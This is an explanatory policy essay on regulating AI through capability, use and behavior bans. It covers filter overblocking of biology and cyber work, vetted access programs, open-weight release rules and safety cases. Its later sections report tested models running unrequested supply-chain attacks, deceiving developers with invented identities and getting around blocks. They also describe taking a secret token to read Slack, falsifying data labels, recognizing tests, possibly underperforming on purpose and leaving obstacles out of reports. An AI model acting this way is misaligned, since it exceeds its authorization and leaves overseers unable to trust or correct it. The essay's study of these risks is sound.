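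Whether a thousand wrong blocks are too many depends on what they cost users and how much harm the filter prevents. If each costs a user a dollar's worth of time, the filter is worthwhile when stopping the malicious request prevents more than $1,000 of expected harm. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) looks for capabilities that carry a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in damage. For a disaster of that size, the filter would be worthwhile if stopping the request reduced the probability of the disaster by just one in ten million. It would not be worthwhile for a scam that costs its victim $200.

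Karnofsky also says that what people lose when beneficial uses are delayed or restricted should count against a precaution, which sets "a high bar" for any burdensome one. He gives fraud as an example of a risk that may not meet that bar, because banks could respond to early incidents by improving their detection before losses became very large.

These averages don't show that a filter most people never notice can amount to a ban for one profession. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic. But the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology requests, so a biologist could hardly use the model for work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cybersecurity defenders were also getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

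### One model under two names

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as both Fable and Mythos. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the latest versions.

A capability ban on models could not permit Fable and forbid Mythos, because they are the same model. A regulator who wanted that result would have to restrict what each version does for its users, or who may use it.

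Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers that detect requests in forbidden areas. The system passes these requests to a less capable Anthropic model instead of refusing them, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote its rules for biology and retrained the classifier on new examples, which it says cut these interventions by about 85% in its tests. Most of the gain was in everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that interventions fell further with Fable 5.2, by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology compared with the previous version.

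Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. If so, much of the earlier overblocking came from a crude filter, and a better filter could remove it without helping attackers. But this is the company's own assessment. Anthropic also reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing of the first version had found no universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards in general, but that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief trial.

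The topics Fable still blocks are closer to the real overlap between dangerous and useful capabilities. The August update left virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked, and Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research. The effect on science in general looks small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. But a broad test can show a small loss even if the safeguards make the model useless to a virologist.

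### Ways to narrow a ban

One option is to forbid only abilities that help people substantially more than existing tools do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 uses two levels of this kind for chemical and biological weapons. At the lower level, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At the higher level, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached only the lower level.

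A threshold like this exempts weak models but does not separate good from bad uses of a strong one. A model that helps a poisoner far more than a textbook does probably helps a vaccine researcher far more too. The baseline also matters, because if "existing tools" includes last year's AI models, each new model may add only a little and none may ever cross the threshold. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem.

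A list of forbidden tasks is more precise. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 may search source code for flaws but may not scan compiled programs for them, generate exploits or carry out penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points). Anthropic also allowed source code searches in Fable 5.1. Allowing these searches favors defenders, who usually have the source code of their own software, while an intruder may have only the compiled program. However, anyone can read open-source code, and defenders need to do some of the forbidden tasks to check whether a reported flaw is real.

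A purpose clause could allow those tasks for defense, much as the general purpose criterion allows a waterworks to hold chlorine. OpenAI offers reduced safeguards for defensive work on systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. Ownership of a system is easier to check than the customer's intentions. Biology has no equally good check, because owning a laboratory does not show what a scientist intends to do with a virus. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

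A developer can also restrict what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's code with Mythos and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Customers can't give Mythos instructions, so they can't ask it to write an attack. This works for tasks with a standard output but less well for research, because researchers often don't know in advance what they will need to ask.

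### Access for vetted users

The remaining option is to decide who may use the capability. OpenAI's Daybreak program for cyber defenders has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen requests about cybersecurity. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often.

OpenAI measured how often the models completed requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login check.

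| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol's trained refusals remained. The test measured how often each model complied, not the quality of its work. On a separate test that required a model to find a known flaw and report it well, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

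OpenAI requires identity checks and legal undertakings, and monitors approved users. Since September 2026 it has also required individual users to have hardware security keys. Precautions like these are needed because anyone who steals an approved account gets a much more helpful tool than the public can. Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own, and OpenAI acknowledges that running models with reduced safeguards adds risk from misalignment as well as misuse.

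Anthropic's program, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*, has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals can apply only for the lowest. For the highest, Anthropic and the US government together review every organization in depth. Anthropic may refuse an applicant because of its work, its country's legal environment or the risk that somebody could force the applicant to share access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It can later narrow or withdraw access.

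### Accepting a ban that is too broad

Some people would accept blocking a lot of harmless work to prevent irreversible harm. Anthropic says it knew that blocking almost all biology in Fable 5 would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. A company can also correct excessive blocking later, as Anthropic partly did within two months, but nobody can recall an engineered virus that has begun to spread.

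But blocking useful research can also cause irreversible harm. A patient may die waiting for a drug that a model could have helped develop sooner. Anthropic says Mythos 5 helped its own protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. This does not mean that drugs would reach patients ten times sooner, because, as Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes, many of the delays in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with science. Still, the harm from blocking such research is real, and it is harder to see than the harm from an attack.

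The argument for broad bans is strongest for biological weapons, as long as qualified scientists can get access quickly. It is weaker for cybersecurity, where victims can often restore their systems and blocking a defender may leave a flaw unrepaired. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for flaws in Firefox. A broad ban also achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another model.

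### Who decides who is trusted

Vetted access reduces the damage a ban does to useful work, but it gives power to whoever does the vetting. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an early version of Mythos. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also depend on an AI company granting them access. Axios adds that this arrangement lets the AI companies make money from dangerous tools while keeping those tools from attackers.

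The blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the vetting to the checks that American banks must make on their customers, which suggests that companies can reasonably be expected to know whom they are helping. But bank checks are based on public law, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI largely write their own criteria and may have a commercial interest in who qualifies.

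Putting a government in charge would not remove the concern. On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, according to DW. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban applied both inside and outside the country. The government lifted it at the end of the month. A foreign hospital securing its own network would have lost access because of its employees' nationality, whatever they used the model for.

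## What happens to a use ban when a model's weights are public?

Vetting customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their cyber models, works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, alter it and run it privately. A use ban still applies to those people, but no company controls their access to the model.

### What a host can do

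A company that hosts a model can enforce a use ban at several points. It makes customers accept terms that forbid the use, and it may check who they are. It screens requests and answers, and it keeps logs that staff can search for patterns no single request would reveal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study and counter jailbreaks, even though this hurts its relations with them. If staff find abuse, the company can close the account, tighten the filters or withdraw the model.

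A host can withdraw a model very quickly. The US order of June 2026 on foreign users reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was removing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), it included American customers because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. A host may therefore know little about its users and still be able to cut off all access to the model.

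The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses most of these options when it publishes the weights.

| What a host can do | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Set terms of use | A license, which a user can ignore |
| Check who the user is | Nothing, because people can pass copies on |
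| Train the model to refuse | The refusals, until someone trains them away |
| Filter requests and answers | Filters only where whoever runs the copy chooses to keep them |
| Keep logs and investigate | Nothing for the developer to see |
| Close an account | No account to close |
| Repair or withdraw the model | A new version, while old copies keep working |

Trained refusals are the only safeguard that comes with downloaded weights, and in recent open models they have been weak. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused a cyber task, but the testers got past this by asking again. According to The Decoder, a joint British and American test found that the safeguards on another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, did not block work on exploits or offensive operations.

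### Use clauses in licenses

A developer that publishes a model can still forbid certain uses in the license. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorts 77 clauses from seven such licenses into 22 types. Almost all the licenses prohibit breaking the law, discrimination and disinformation. Some, including the license for Meta's Llama 2, also prohibit military uses such as building weapons. Anyone who passes on a modified version must include the original restrictions.

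These clauses are common but far from universal. McDuff and colleagues found that in January 2024, 24% of the 174,163 licensed model repositories on Hugging Face used Responsible AI Licenses, a family of licenses with use clauses. Over half used the Apache or MIT license, neither of which restricts use. Some of the most popular models did not use Responsible AI Licenses.

The clauses rely on contract and copyright law, so enforcement falls mainly to the developer. It has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and bring a case. Courts have not yet settled how copyright applies to AI models. If a foreign army's researchers adapted Llama 2 to plan attacks, they would break the license, but Meta might learn of it only if they published their work. Meta would then have to sue the army, probably in the army's own country.

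Commercial clauses are easier to enforce. Llama 2's license sets additional terms for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Kimi K3's license requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Companies that large cannot easily hide what they are running. A license could also require large hosts to filter requests, though this would not affect people who run their own copies.

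### How long the closed models' lead lasts

If only closed models have a new capability, their hosts can enforce a ban on using it. This lasts until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

| Measured by | What it compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
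| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber capability | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The general figures come from Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many tests into one index. The May figure is an average since January 2026. The October 2026 figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the last two rows do not show that the gap has widened again.

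AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such networks. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, so success on them does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

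In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. If open models lag by four to seven months, they would match these models between August and November. But AISI warns that its results cannot be used to predict whether open models will reproduce those jumps. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in late July, was still far behind the leading American models at writing exploits.

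Even seven months is a short time for a government to respond. The EU's first AI prohibitions only became enforceable six months after they took effect. A ban on using a new capability might therefore lose the help of hosts before any authority is ready to enforce it.

### The release as the point of decision

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can control who gets them. A government that wants to prevent a forbidden use, not just punish it, therefore has to act before publication, while one known company can still decide who gets the model.

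A ban on using AI for cyberattacks does not cover a company that only publishes a model able to write attack software, because the company has not attacked anyone. To cover publication, the government would need a rule such as "nobody may publish the weights of a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack by itself." That rule has the same aim as a use ban, but it binds developers and depends on a test of capability. Because users can undo a model's refusals, testers would have to remove those refusals before testing, or establish that the developer had durably removed the dangerous knowledge.

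Some developers already limit what they release. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities before release. Open models therefore lag behind closed ones partly because of companies' choices, and a release rule could lengthen the lag.

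A release rule could also require a delay instead of a permanent ban. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organizations about flaws in their systems. But such warnings cover only flaws already found. Epoch AI later reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Delay would help even less against biological weapons, because human bodies can't be patched like software.

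### Release rules in Europe, China and the United States

The EU's ban on fake intimate images is close to a rule on releasing models, because it requires adequate safeguards even in an image generator that is free to download. But it doesn't cover images that users can make only after "significant technical modification", so regulators will have to decide whether retraining an open model to remove its safeguards is significant. If it is, weak safeguards may be enough; otherwise, a developer may have to keep the relevant images out of the training data or not publish the model.

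China has proposed a more direct rule. In October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would require a license to export the weights of certain large models. It applies to a model that meets any one of three conditions, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
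- it ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations

According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the Ministry of Commerce has said that the controls would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Foreigners could therefore use a model that they could not download without a license. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on large models mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property. On that reading, the draft is a release rule, but its main purpose is not to prevent misuse.

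The draft also has gaps. It exempts technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk thinks gives companies a reason to publish before the rule becomes final. Developers could also avoid the rule by designing models with slightly under two trillion parameters. The ministry plans automatic licenses for open-source releases, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, which suggests it would record such releases more often than refuse them. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes a separate item that would prohibit exporting certain technologies that generate malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure. In early December the catalogue changes were still a proposal, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*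 (2026), though companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies.

The United States has no comparable rule. Sharma writes that a true ban on downloads might not be lawful, and that Congress has enacted restrictions only through the government's own purchasing, for example by ordering DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems. The Trump administration was reportedly considering making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, but that would not reach someone running a private copy. It is also unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

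The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is the wrong way round if the purpose is to prevent misuse, because a developer can repair or withdraw a closed model after a mistake, but not an open one. A Tech Policy Press article calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open and closed models alike should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

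A national release rule also applies only to developers within the country's reach. An American rule would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, and Americans could then download it.

### Do use bans still work without control of the model?

Hosts keep some control even over open models, because many people use them through a service. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as companies that can offer these models. The hosts can filter requests and close accounts just as a developer can. This may be enough to enforce a ban on reading employees' emotions, since most employers would buy the software from a supplier that regulators can find. Control by hosts is much less useful against a few determined attackers, who can choose the least careful host or run the model themselves.

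Running a large model privately takes powerful hardware, which investigators might be able to trace, but the amount of computing needed is modest. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models. Those estimates use the prices of hosted services, which spread the cost of machines over many customers. Someone renting servers for a private copy would pay more, but renting servers is not suspicious in itself. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models within a year. Hardware checks might therefore delay misuse by some months, but they would not prevent it for long.

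Criminal law applies whichever model an offender uses. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organizations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. Police can still follow stolen data, payments and the servers behind an attack, but the model's developer cannot give them a log of what the hackers typed or warn them about failed attempts. The lack of this information matters less when victims can complain and courts can compensate them, and most when the first successful misuse could kill thousands of people.

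Openness also has benefits that a release rule would reduce. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to another company, and researchers can study its internal workings. Nobody can take away a model that users have downloaded, which makes a use ban hard to enforce but also protects those users from losing access. Customers who relied on Fable 5, by contrast, lost it overnight in June.

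Defenders also benefit from public weights. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organization, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a ransomware group, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

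These benefits are a good reason not to ban all open models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that even Anthropic, which does not publish the weights of its leading models, opposes a blanket ban. An article in Just Security recommends deciding model by model. It warns that export controls would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

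The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and the institute concedes that the range of capability that meets both conditions may be narrow.

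## How could a developer show that a system will not cross a behavioral line?

A rule about publishing weights can depend on what a model is able to do, and one successful test is enough to show that a model has a capability. It is harder to show that a system will never do something, because a developer can test only some of the situations it will operate in. The evidence may come from test scenarios or records of real use. A developer can combine these in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated setting.

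### What clean tests prove

Suppose a system breaks a rule with probability p each time it runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs contain no breach is (1 − p)^n. After a clean record, statisticians often calculate a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the value of p that would make such a record only 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

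| Tests without a breach | Upper bound on the failure rate | Breaches at that rate, with a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 a day |
| About 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the tests alone can't show that.

Testers can learn more from each test by focusing on situations in which a breach is possible. If only one run in a thousand gives a system a chance to copy itself, ten thousand clean tests of that situation would reduce the bound from 300 breaches a day to 0.3. But testers have to know which situations matter. AISI bases some of its scenarios on past incidents, and it calls finding new kinds of failure an urgent open problem, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite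 being told not to* (2026).

### Measured rates of unrequested acts

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 by giving it difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so it could not reach any real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.

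Astra carried out a complete supply chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Nobody had asked for these attacks. Astra also invented identities to deceive the simulated software's developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

These rates partly measure skill, since a weaker model might attempt an attack and fail. Skill probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the two older models.

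Astra did much better than Sol in most other tests, including several that OpenAI reported when it released the model. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, ran the test on false data labels.

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model blocks a command | Retrying the command or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
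| A warning or "access denied" message appears | Looking for another way past the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| A forbidden shortcut is available in a very hard hacking task | Attacking the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| Simulated research on AI welfare | Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| AISI's simulated cyber challenge | Completing a supply chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The hacking task and AISI's challenge both tested whether a model would attack something outside its assignment. In the hacking task, OpenAI planted the answer in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked that service, but it often attacked the simulated internet targets in AISI's challenge. A regulator who saw only the hacking task result might have concluded that Astra stays within its assignment.

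Small changes to a test can also alter the rate greatly. OpenAI reports a rate of 12% (60 of 499 runs) for AISI's challenge, and it is unclear why this is lower than 29.2%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, the count fell to 2 of 500 runs. In Apollo's test, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but in none of 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm that false data would cause.

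The 3/n calculation assumes that tests are a random sample of use, but testers choose their scenarios. Ten thousand runs of one scenario provide good evidence about that scenario and little about others. The choice of scenarios can bias the estimated failure rate in either direction. OpenAI picked the hardest hacking tasks, which probably made failures more common than in ordinary work, but test scenarios may also miss what a determined attacker would try. The OECD.AI article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that statistical error bounds are not enough because people find jailbreaks by searching for them, not by chance.

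AISI's test also showed that a behavior rule has to define what counts as permission. Astra often asked for approval before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A rule against acting "without human approval" would need to specify whether such a reply qualifies.

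### Models that recognize tests

A system may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they usually measure it by looking for remarks about being tested in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at high effort. These are probably underestimates, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

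This makes good results less informative. Suppose a system recognizes half of 10,000 tests as tests and behaves well in those, regardless of how it would behave elsewhere. Only the other 5,000 are evidence about real use, so the upper bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. If the system recognizes every test, a clean record is not evidence of how it behaves outside tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

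Evaluation awareness can also make a system look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If it attacked only because it had worked out that no one could get hurt, the 29.2% figure would be much weaker evidence about its behavior in real settings. But a model can wrongly conclude that it is in a simulation. In earlier incidents, models from other developers mistook parts of a real environment for a simulation before acting outside their assignments.

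Disguising a test from the system being tested is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described putting an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, after trying to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Models' awareness that they are being tested seems to be growing. thezvi's blog review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models had similar results on most alignment tests. If a model recognizes more tests and its scores stay the same, the scores are weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

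### Records of real use

Records of real use avoid some of these problems because the tasks are genuine. But a new model has no such records until people use it, and by then a breach could already do harm.

OpenAI partly avoided this problem by replaying old work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Sol and Astra each produce a new ending. A language model simulated the responses of any tools they used. Another model then tried to identify the genuine ending and chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. If the simulation were indistinguishable from real work, the figure would be about 50%.

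Astra received 34 flags, a rate of 0.063%, for behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Sol received 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were being duplicated. Astra took a secret access token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages, with no sign that anyone had allowed this.

Astra did better than Sol overall but received more flags for searching for credentials such as passwords, which would matter if the red line were a ban on breaking into computers. Neither model received a flag at the most serious level, which covers behavior that is part of a broader harmful plan. By the 3/n calculation, 54,218 tasks without such a flag are still compatible with a rate of up to about 55 per million.

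Replaying real work reduced evaluation awareness but did not remove it. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so those tasks do not explain its advantage.

Records also contain only what someone notices. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information. Monitors that see only a model's actions can catch highly destructive ones, but they struggle to tell honest mistakes from deliberate underperformance. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher who works on monitoring, said he was "very worried" that Astra was underperforming on purpose on safety tasks it disliked, according to the AI publication Transformer. This is one insider's suspicion, but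 OpenAI's monitors may be unable to confirm or dismiss it.

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected behavior by its models, starting with six cases. The company said the cases should not be taken as evidence of how often such behavior occurs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). To calculate a rate, a regulator would also need to know how many tasks the company checked and how reliably it could spot a breach.

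### Building a safety case

Since neither tests nor records are sufficient, a developer has to explain why the evidence supports a conclusion about untested situations. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have long served this purpose in other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced systems should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

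A developer might argue that its agent will not break into other people's computers because three things would all have to go wrong. The agent would have to escape its sandbox, which might happen in one run in 1,000. It would then have to attack someone, perhaps one time in 1,000, and the monitors would have to miss the attack, perhaps one time in 100. Multiplying these invented figures gives one breach in 100 million runs, or one every 100 days at a million runs a day. Testing directly for a rate that low would take about 300 million runs without a breach.

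Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. An agent that is good at escaping a sandbox may also be good at avoiding monitors, so the two safeguards could fail together. AISI warned that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. A convincing safety case would therefore need to test the safeguards together, against a model that is trying to defeat them.

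In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models develop new and complex behavior as they become more capable.

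*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes proposed guidelines for training a model to behave, containing it and monitoring it. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognize tests, set levels at which they must stop, keep records that agents cannot alter, and have a system that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines do not apply to deployment, where the public would encounter most breaches.

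By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A developer can more easily show that a model has no opportunity to cross a line than that it is disposed not to, but a customer's agent often needs the internet to be useful.

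### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model, because of the update's behavior. The company said it was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's High and Critical levels, by contrast, concern what a model can do.

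OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 shows that a developer can measure behavior well enough to act on it, even at a commercial cost. It is a weaker precedent for a red line, because the model fell short of the company's own expectations, not a fixed public limit. Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In OpenAI's tests, this version was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, which is similar to one of the reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met a standard that GPT-6.1 had failed.

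### Who has to prove it

Stuart Russell and other members of the World Economic Forum council want developers to give high-confidence guarantees that their systems will not cross behavioral red lines, as regulators require in aviation and nuclear energy. They call formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that software has a stated property, the gold standard, but they accept other methods. They also want the requirement to be too demanding for a simple output filter to satisfy.

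The OECD.AI article takes this position further. It argues that once policymakers have defined a line precisely enough, developers must prove that their systems will not cross it, or else redesign them. The article concedes that developers of many current systems based on language models "probably" cannot prove this, because nobody understands the models' internal workings well enough and because the models learn by imitating people, who do many things a red line would forbid. It would keep the requirement anyway, arguing that regulators can demand a very low failure rate from a nuclear plant before its prospective operator knows how to achieve it, and that the necessary level of safety depends on how much protection people need, not on what developers can achieve.

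A good reason to place the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the models, the logs and the test results, so a regulator who had to prove that a system was dangerous would depend on them for most of the evidence.

Critics could object that a requirement no current model can meet amounts to a ban on general-purpose models. Supporters could reply that the ban would end when someone built a system that passed. But millions of people already use these models, whereas a nuclear regulator can refuse a plant before anyone depends on it. Withdrawing the models would also remove uses that have nothing to do with the red line.

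The objection is weaker if a developer has to prove only what a system can access. A developer that could not prove its model would never break into computers might still show that a particular product had no network access and no way to run code. The rule would then keep the model out of agents with open internet access, a heavy restriction but much less than a ban on the model. Limiting access doesn't work for lines that a system can cross with words alone. The council's list includes defamation, and requiring near-certain proof that a chatbot will never libel anyone would take nearly every chatbot off the market to prevent a harm that courts can usually compensate.

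## When an instructed AI agent does something forbidden, is that a use or a behavior?

A person who orders an agent to do something forbidden breaks a use ban, and the agent may also break a behavior ban. Most of the agent incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 were less simple, because someone gave an agent a legitimate task and the agent chose a forbidden way to do it.

The table orders cases by how much of the forbidden act a person asked for. In every row, the act is breaking into a computer without its owner's permission. A broad behavior ban covers the act whether or not anyone requested it, while a narrow one covers it only if nobody requested it.

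| Who wanted the break-in | Example | Breach of a use ban? | Breach of a broad behavior ban? | Breach of a narrow behavior ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered it | A user tells an agent to break into a competitor's server | Yes | Yes | No |
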